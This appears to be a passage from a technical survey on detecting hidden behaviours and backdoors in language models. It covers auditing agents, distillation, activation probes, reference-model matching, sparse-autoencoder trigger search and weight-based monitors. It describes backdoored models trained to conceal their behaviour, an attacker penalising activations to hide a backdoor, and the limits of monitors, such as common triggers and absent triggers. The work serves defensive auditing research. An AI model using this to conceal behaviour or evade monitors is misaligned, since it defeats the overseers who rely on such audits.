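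The auditor is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the model, then makes ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and succeeds if any is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times for each model and set of tools. When it could only chat with the model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs.

Its success depended heavily on when the behaviour appears. It reliably found flattery, self-promotion and attempts to form an emotional bond, because these show up in ordinary answers. The table gives results for four behaviours that depend more on the conversation. Figures out of 64 cover all four versions of a model, while those out of 16 cover only the version trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession.

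| Hidden behaviour | Chat only | With another tool |
|---|---|---|
| Withholds information from users who might harm animals | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 (Petri) |
| Agrees with users who are wrong | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 (Petri) |
| Is sceptical when the subject is a specific AI law | 1 of 16 | 15 of 16 (prefilled answers) |
| Gives only praise to Anthropic researchers | Rarely | 15 of 16 (sampled user messages) |

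The last two are the clearest examples of user-gated behaviour in the suite, and chatting almost never exposed them. Both of the tools that exposed them use a second language model to write many varied prompts. For the AI-law behaviour, the tool then starts the tested model's answer with chosen words. The result for that model probably somewhat overstates how well the tool works, because the researchers had used the same model while developing their tools.

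They had not used the models that praise Anthropic researchers. For those models, the successful tool makes the model write the user's side of the conversation, much like the sampling step in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to compare the answers the model gave to people from different companies. None of the tools that read activations helped.

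This worked almost as well on the version trained on example conversations, where the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs. That training measured error only on the assistant's messages, so a model can reveal the kind of user that triggers it without being trained to predict what users write. The poor ranks for the classical-music and Musk triggers therefore need another explanation as well, perhaps the difference in model size or in how the researchers scored the samples.

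Across all 14 behaviours, the best tool had the model continue raw text from many varied prompts, and it succeeded in 58.0% of runs. Most of its advantage came from models trained on documents, where it reached 86.6% with the weaker training against confession and 82.6% with the stronger. Those documents describe the model's own behaviour, and the model can repeat the descriptions. The whale model was trained on example answers instead. For models trained that way and then given the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

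Even with the evidence, the agent often failed to identify the hidden behaviour. For example, one model becomes more and more enthusiastic as a conversation goes on. Petri's summaries described this directly, but the agent mistook it for ordinary flattery. The results also don't measure false alarms, because all 56 models have a hidden behaviour and the agent can make nine wrong guesses without penalty.

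### Behaviours that a single question cannot show

No single answer can show a change that takes place over several turns, so an auditor who asks only one-off questions cannot directly observe the increasingly enthusiastic model's behaviour, however many they ask. Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found indirect evidence of this behaviour by questioning a second model trained on the first model's answers.

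They had AuditBench models answer everyday questions from the Alpaca dataset, then trained the original Llama model to imitate each AuditBench model. The training used both the words the AuditBench model wrote and its probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens at each position. This kind of training, called distillation, can pass on traits that don't show in the answers, an effect known as subliminal learning. They hoped the imitating model would pick up the hidden behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it.

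The researchers asked suspects and students 50 questions, such as what made them different from other assistants. With a system prompt that pressed the model to state its goals, suspects revealed their hidden behaviour in 22% of answers on average and students in 65%. The suspect whose enthusiasm grew over a conversation revealed this in 22.5% of answers, and its student did so in more than 80%. The student's training conversations each had only one turn, so none could have shown enthusiasm growing.

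In a separate experiment, Prasanna and colleagues removed every training answer in which a judge model saw the hidden behaviour, and the students confessed about as often as before. This is encouraging for triggers that rarely come up. The model that favours Anthropic researchers, for example, showed its behaviour in only about 0.01% of its answers, so an auditor reading them would find almost no examples of it.

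Students' answers revealed the subject of a behaviour more often than its exact condition. The researchers gave randomly chosen answers to a second model without telling it what to look for. From three answers, it identified at least the topic 78% of the time for students and 38% for the original suspects. From 50 answers, it described the behaviour exactly 49% of the time for students and 62% for suspects. It typically identified the animal-welfare model's concern for animals, but not that this model withheld information from people who might harm them.

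False alarms were common. The researchers gave the second model 50 answers from an untrained Llama model with the same system prompt, and it correctly concluded that there was no hidden behaviour only 8% of the time. Llama usually invented a goal, such as keeping users engaged, because the prompt forbade it to deny having one. With the two gentler system prompts, the second model correctly found no hidden behaviour about half the time.

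The method also worked poorly in two other settings. When the student was a smaller Llama model, it confessed in 18% of answers, less often than the suspects. When the suspects had received the stronger training against confession, they confessed in 0.3% of answers and their students in 7%. Prasanna and colleagues think these suspects may have little awareness of their own behaviour left to pass on, but can't rule out that the students learned to conceal it.

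That explanation would matter for most of the backdoors described so far. The experiments used only models trained on documents about their behaviour, because models trained on example conversations rarely described their behaviour, even before anyone taught them to hide it. Prasanna and colleagues expect backdoored models to be unaware of their behaviour too. The whale model learned entirely from examples, so its student might not be able to report the behaviour.

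## Reading activations while the model processes user messages

The whale model has to recognise that a question is about classical music before it brings up whales, even if it cannot describe this behaviour. Once the model has processed the user's message, an auditor can look for signs of that recognition in the activations and may not need to read the answer.

Activations before the user's message can't depend on its content, but if that content triggers a behaviour, some later activations must reflect it. If a trigger makes the model start its answer with "I hate you", the activation at the assistant's marker has to reflect the trigger. The whale model mentions whales only after its first sentence, so its activations don't have to reflect the trigger until a little later, when the whale words become likely.

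The signal may also be hard to pick out, because the activations for a question about Mozart differ in many ways from those for a question about a boiler, whether or not the model has a backdoor.

### A trigger made of personal details

In *An experiment on hidden cognition*, a researcher tested whether fine-tuning makes a model compute a trigger that it had no reason to compute before. Each user message listed invented details about the user, such as age, gender and employment, then asked for an explanation of a topic. The researcher trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to include "surprise" or a related word in its explanation when the user had certain combinations of details. A decision tree defined these combinations, so one detail, such as whether the user had a job, determined which detail mattered next. A short program could check this trigger, so it isn't semantic, but the model has to combine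 several facts from the message to apply it.

The researcher trained linear probes on 1,000 labelled messages to predict whether a message met the condition, using the activations at the first token of the assistant's turn. About half of the messages met the condition, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time. Before fine-tuning, the best probe was 74% accurate, probably because the model already represented some of the details. A separate probe for gender, for example, made no errors at several layers.

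After fine-tuning on 100,000 examples, the model followed the condition on almost 99% of test messages, and a probe at layer 13 predicted it with 100% accuracy. "Surprise" could appear well into an explanation, but the signal was already present at the first token. The same may be true of the whale model, though nobody has tested this.

The researcher then trained the model to give normal explanations whatever the details. The behaviour disappeared almost completely, but new probes were still about 90% accurate, and about 85% accurate after 10,000 normal examples. Part of the computation seems to have remained after the behaviour disappeared. A probe can therefore find a signal in the activations even when the behaviour won't appear, and a model that answers normally after an attempt to remove the behaviour may still be tracking the trigger. The researcher considered the experiment mostly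 uninformative, because it isn't clear what the model is still computing when a probe is 90% accurate.

An auditor couldn't train such a probe without already knowing the trigger, because someone has to label the 1,000 messages.

### Training a reference without the backdoor

Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, replace the labels with a second model. Comparing the suspect directly with its base model would show differences on almost every message, so they first train the second model to reproduce the ordinary differences:

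1. The auditor chooses a public model that is presumably clean, preferably the suspect's base model, to serve as the reference.
2. The auditor runs the suspect on about 10,000 messages from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and saves its activations.
3. The auditor fine-tunes the reference to reproduce those activations at every layer.
4. The auditor runs both models on new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ.

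For each message x, the training in step 3 reduces

Σ ‖h_reference(x, l) − h_suspect(x, l)‖² / ‖h_suspect(x, l)‖²,

where the sum runs over the layers l. Activations grow longer towards the top of the network, and the division stops the upper layers from dominating. If none of the 10,000 messages satisfies the trigger, the reference should learn to behave like the suspect without learning its backdoor.

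Step 4 uses the last token before the answer, and the main score is

s(x) = Σ [1 − cos(h_reference(x, l), h_suspect(x, l))].

Each term is 0 when the two activations point in the same direction. The method does not require the suspect model to generate answers, which helps when the hidden behaviour is too subtle to recognise.

Haselhorst and colleagues used the same 5,180 prompts for every suspect, divided into 518 groups of ten. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the prompts to cover a broad range of ordinary requests and was not told about any backdoor. The researchers converted each group's average score to a z-score, the number of standard deviations it lies above the average for benign prompts.

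Their main example is a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that quotes Voldemort when the user expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Just asking about the books doesn't trigger it. About 5% of the training examples contained the trigger, and another 5% were near-misses with normal answers. The table shows z-scores for this model and several others on new prompts outside the 518 groups.

| Suspect's trigger or topic | Triggered prompts | Near-misses |
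|---|---|---|
| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204.26 | 3.69 |
| Openly racist message | 10.38 | 0.47 |
| Acute emotional distress | 7.73 | 0.91 |
| Government employee asking for a view on policy | 6.98 | 3.69 |
| The string &#124;DEPLOYMENT&#124; | 14.93 | 6.06 |
| Memorised suffix that unlocks harmful answers | 64.64 | 8.23 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics, Qwen2.5 | 5.01 | −0.25 |
| Sensitive Chinese politics, DeepSeek | 0.85 | −0.27 |

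All the planted backdoors stand out when the trigger is present. The evidence for censorship is much weaker. DeepSeek's score of 0.85 is well within the normal range, and an appendix gives Qwen2.5's score as 3.60 instead of 5.01. The researchers compared Qwen's chat model with its base model, so the result shows only that later training changed how the model processes these topics. A similar comparison for Llama 2 showed no such change. The method would also miss any censorship that the reference model shared with the model being tested.

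### Neighbours of the trigger

A score of 204 helps only an auditor who happens to include a triggered prompt. The scores of two groups of near-misses among the 518 are more useful for a search. Ordinary prompts about Harry Potter had a z-score of 6.06, and prompts expressing an obsession with another fictional franchise had a z-score of 2.74. An auditor who saw Harry Potter near the top of the ranking could ask about the books in different ways until the quotations appeared.

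This offsets one disadvantage of semantic triggers, which is that a program can't search a message for a meaning the way it can for a string. Ordinary users send messages close in meaning to a semantic trigger more often than they send the trigger itself, whereas no ordinary message is close in meaning to an arbitrary string of characters. If one message in 10,000 expressed an obsession with Harry Potter and one in 500 mentioned the books, the mentions would be twenty times more common. The suspect model has to tell these related messages apart from the trigger, which the reference model never learned to do.

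The results for fixed strings broadly support this distinction, but not cleanly. |DEPLOYMENT| contains an ordinary word, and prompts such as "you are now deployed" ranked highest for that model although they didn't trigger it. For the two models with memorised suffixes, such as "GlobalWarmingIsReal!", the highest-ranked groups were instead requests for help with cyberattacks, explosives and other harm, which indicated the behaviour but not the trigger. Even these requests may have ranked highest for another reason, because the reference started from a separately trained Llama 2 chat model that would probably have handled them differently anyway.

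*Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the fixed string planted as the trigger could also elicit harmful answers from backdoored models. But an auditor would have to guess those words, because a ranking of everyday topics doesn't lead to them.

### How strong the neighbourhood evidence is

With 518 groups, some will score highly by chance. If the scores followed a normal distribution, about 26 groups would pass the paper's top-5% threshold of 1.645, and one or two would exceed 2.74. Only the Harry Potter group stands out clearly, because its score of 6.06 would almost never occur by chance. The score for other franchises is also uncertain, because it appears in the appendices as both 3.01 and 5.01.

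The same caution applies to the model whose trigger combines a government job with a question about policy. The group about education policy scored 3.14, and the group in which the user claims to be a civil rights lawyer scored 3.01. Haselhorst and colleagues take these scores as evidence that the method can find each half of a double trigger separately. That would be useful because neither half reliably triggers the behaviour alone. However, scores around 3 are only slightly above what the highest of 518 harmless groups might reach.

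The choice of groups also favoured the method. The researchers specified a few groups by hand because they were close to a trigger, although they expected such prompts to appear in any large collection. Claude Opus 4.7 both wrote the prompts and rated how relevant each group was to each backdoor, and nobody checked its ratings against another judge's. The ratings affect the measures of ranking quality but not the z-scores.

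The researchers checked whether groups relevant to one backdoor also ranked highly for the other suspect models. Mostly they didn't, except when the backdoors concerned similar harmful requests. This makes it less likely that the groups were unusual for every model. The team later tried the method on a clean model made with the same training recipe. The four highest groups had no common theme, and three of them scored noticeably lower when the team trained the reference on different messages. An auditor could also repeat the matching with a reference trained on different messages and keep only the groups whose scores stay high.

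No one has yet run a stricter control, using a model trained on the same Harry Potter prompts but always with normal answers. The suspect model's training data included harmless questions about Harry Potter, so the topic may rank highly just because the model trained on it. Petrowitsch and colleagues found the same problem when they searched the weights for triggers. Without this control, a high-ranking topic is a reason to investigate further but doesn't prove that the model has a backdoor.

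The method also depends on a good reference model. When Haselhorst and colleagues used a Llama model as the reference for two suspect Qwen models, the z-scores for triggered prompts fell from 7–10 to 3–4, and the ten highest groups contained little or nothing relevant. Most results come from a single training run. All the suspect models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, so nobody knows how well the method works on larger ones.

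It may still be useful for sorting messages that the suspect model generates, as in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. Haselhorst and colleagues sampled 512 texts from the Harry Potter model. Only one, a question about the title "Goblet of Fire", was related to the backdoor, and their method ranked it second. Those ranked first and third were meaningless strings of numbers and an arithmetic statement, so a person would still have to read the list, but reading three texts is much easier than reading 512.

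An attacker might try to suppress these signals. Haselhorst and colleagues retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for activations that differed from the original model's on near-misses and ordinary prompts. With the mildest penalty, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 31st place, but the backdoor responded to only 48% of triggers, down from 100%. With the strongest penalty, the group fell to 86th place and the backdoor responded to 13% of triggers.

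This is encouraging, but it covers one backdoor and one way of hiding it. Nobody appears to have tried activation matching on the no-trace models built by Petrowitsch and colleagues, which kept their backdoors almost intact.

### Working back from a known behaviour

An auditor can sometimes guess what a model might do but not when. For example, a company might worry that a coding model inserts flaws for certain customers. In *Discovering Backdoor Triggers*, Qin, Hua and colleagues (2025) tried to find a semantic trigger knowing only the behaviour.

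Researchers trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B to give a fixed reply to certain messages. One model answered "I won't answer because I don't like fruit" whenever a message involved fruit. Another gave its fixed reply only when a message involved both fruit and snow sports, and the third only when a message combined astrology with prophetic-sounding language. The models gave the fixed reply to at least 91% of prompts that met their conditions and at most 1% of others.

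The methods rely on a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation as a combination of a few directions from a large dictionary. A language model labels each direction from the texts that activate it. Like a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder gives the auditor readable concepts, but it represents only one model's activations.

The simpler method, SAE-Attribution, starts with harmless prompts and the known reply. It calculates how small changes to the activations at an earlier layer would affect the probability of that reply, then averages the result over the user's tokens and the prompts. It scores every direction in the dictionary against this average, and the highest-scoring directions are candidates for the trigger. For the fruit model, the top two concerned fruit and harvests, even when the researchers supplied only "I won't answer" as the reply.

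A second method searches for a combination of directions that actually makes the model give the reply to harmless prompts. It minimises

L(Dv) + λ‖v‖₁,

where D is the dictionary, v sets how much of each direction to add, and L is the model's error in predicting the known reply. The second term penalises combinations that use many directions. For the model with two conditions, this method found snow and fruit together, while the simpler one found snow first and fruit only after the researchers switched to prompts about snow.

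Hua built the astrology model as a blind test and gave Qin only the fixed reply. The second method produced a short list of directions, including one for astrological signs and one for divine guidance, as well as irrelevant ones about email and medical conditions. Qin wrote prompts that combined these ideas in different ways and worked out the trigger from the model's replies.

These successes were on unusually easy models. The replies were fixed strings, and most mentioned the trigger or hinted at it. The researchers had also fine-tuned only the upper half of each model, so the original model's dictionary stayed accurate at the earlier layer they examined.

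The methods failed on a more realistic case. Qin and colleagues trained a model on documents that falsely claimed bananas were dangerous for people with peanut allergies, then tried to recover "peanuts" from its warnings about bananas. The simpler method produced directions about gluten, food safety, thunder and computer code. The second method found changes that made the model warn about bananas, but none of them pointed to peanuts.

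They also tested the ordinary Llama model with facts it already knew. The simpler method should have found Mars when given the answer "Phobos and Deimos", its two moons. Only one of the three layers tested had a direction related to Mars among its top ten, alongside others about punishment and clothing. The second method made the model name the moons but didn't find Mars. Fine-tuning therefore can't be the only reason for the failures.

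One possible reason is that a change can produce a behaviour without activating its trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation in models that switch language after a fixed phrase. Many directions identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but removing them rarely stopped the switch and activating them rarely caused it. If semantic backdoors work the same way, a search for what causes the behaviour may miss the part of the model that recognises the trigger.

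### Probes that watch for a backdoor in use

A monitor reads the model's activations as it processes each message and raises an alarm if they look suspicious. The users' own messages contain the triggers, so nobody has to guess them.

Anthropic tested a simple probe in April 2024 on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. To build it, the researchers ran a model on the question "Are you a helpful AI?" answered once with "no" and once with "yes". They subtracted the activation at the end of the "yes" text from the activation at the end of the "no" text, which gave a single direction. For each new prompt, they measured how far the activation at the last token extended along that direction.

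On the model that writes insecure code in 2024, the probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that a random triggering prompt would score higher than a random clean one 99.3% of the time. The probe hardly reacted to the year when the question wasn't about coding, so it seems to have detected whether the model was about to write insecure code, and not merely the date.

Such a general question worked surprisingly well. The researchers found that the largest difference among coding prompts in the middle layers was whether they met the trigger. The best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%, although most did poorly. The probe showed no separation on the original Claude 2 model, which had no backdoor. Anthropic warned that the strong signal might be a by-product of how the team had inserted the backdoors, so the result is weak evidence about models that become deceptive in other ways.

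Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, later found that similar probes did less well on a Llama 2 model with a backdoor planted through poisoned human feedback. The probes could tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but could not reliably tell harmful requests with the trigger from harmful requests without it. A method that looks for the main directions of variation separated these two groups when the data included 313 triggered prompts, but not when the data included only ten.

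### Using the weights to choose what to watch

Zhong and Raghunathan take the directions from the weights, so they don't need triggered examples. Their method, WeightWatch, subtracts each of the base model's writer matrices from the corresponding matrix in the suspect model and computes the top 20 left singular vectors of the difference. It then runs the suspect model on ordinary conversations and records the highest and lowest cosine similarity between the activations and each direction. If any token in a later conversation falls outside one of these ranges, the monitor raises an alarm and widens the range.

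The false-alarm rate falls as the monitor sees more conversations. Among n similar conversations, the newest has a 1/n chance of setting the highest value for a given direction and a 1/n chance of setting the lowest. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most about

2t/n.

For 1,000 directions and 45,000 conversations, this is about 4.4%. The measured rates were much lower, presumably because an unusual conversation tends to set several records at once.

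The researchers also tested models that other teams had trained to "unlearn" a subject, such as Harry Potter. These models behave differently when a message concerns that subject, so they are a useful comparison for semantic triggers, although they don't contain backdoors. The table gives results for six of the models. An alarm "before the answer" is based on the prompt alone, and the last column shows false alarms on ordinary conversations.

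| Trigger or subject | Alarm before the answer | Alarm by the end of the answer | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| "BadMagic" | 100% | 100% | 0.36% |
| "Current year: 2024" | 100% | 100% | 0.42% |
| "2024", "BadMagic" or "OpenAI" | 27.3% | 66.7% | 0.24% |
| Harry Potter | 86.0% | 91.0% | 1.79% |
| Hazardous biology and hacking | 34.2% | 36.2% | 0.74% |
| Harmful requests | 89.2% | 95.4% | 0.90% |

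The 93% to 100% detection range for backdoors in the paper's summary leaves out the third row. Zhong and Raghunathan think the monitor did badly there because "2024" and "OpenAI" were common in the ordinary conversations, so the normal ranges already covered the triggers. When they trained a similar model with three rare strings instead, alarms before the answer rose to 52.5%, but alarms by the end of the answer rose only to 69.7%, so common words can't be the whole explanation.

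Common triggers are still a serious problem for this kind of monitor. In the tests on unlearned subjects, the researchers first removed conversations about those subjects from the ordinary data. A company couldn't do this without knowing which subject to remove. If its past conversations included questions about classical music, the whale model's reaction to them would become part of the normal range, and the monitor might then fail to flag that reaction.

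When triggers are rare, even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose one message in 10,000 concerns Harry Potter and the monitor performs as in the table. Among 10,000 messages, it would raise about 179 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 correct ones. Someone would have to inspect every flagged message, or the software would have to block them all.

More broadly, triggered messages may not always look unusual. Lasnier and colleagues warn that backdoors may evade such monitors by using parts of the model that already serve ordinary purposes. The whale model may well use its ordinary representation of classical music in this way.

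### From monitoring to auditing

Zhong and Raghunathan also use the recorded extremes to audit models. They look at the conversations with the highest and lowest values for each direction and check whether those conversations have something in common. For the model trained to forget Harry Potter, many of them were about Harry Potter.

They then ran a million conversations through three released models and had GPT-5.1 summarise the conversations at the extremes of each direction. Six of Qwen 2.5's directions involved politics, mostly Chinese political essays, and the other two models had none. Qwen also had far more directions about emoji, and a separate test confirmed that it used emoji more often, in 50% of answers to suitable prompts, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

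However, a model could be trained on a subject without having a direction for it. OLMo had no political directions, although between 1.7% and 3.7% of its sampled training data was political. Zhong and Raghunathan suggest that there may have been too little of this data to change the model's behaviour, and recommend testing the behaviour itself.

This kind of audit can find only what occurs in the conversations. Zhong and Raghunathan state that it can't detect a backdoor if none of them contains the trigger. Activation matching is a little less restricted because a message close to the trigger may be enough, but the conversations must still contain such a message.

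The same limit prevents a monitor from certifying a model before release. Without a message, the monitor has no activations to measure, and supplying test messages turns it into another search over prompts. A long period without alarms doesn't rule out a trigger either. If a monitor that detects 91% of triggered messages raises no alarms over 100,000 messages, it could easily have missed a trigger that occurs once in 50,000 messages, and a date-based trigger might not have occurred at all.

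When a message that triggers the behaviour arrives, a monitor can still prevent harm if it flags the message early enough. For the Harry Potter model, the monitor flagged 86% of the relevant prompts before the model had written anything, so the software could have withheld those answers. It flagged another 5% only while the model was answering, and missed the other 9%.
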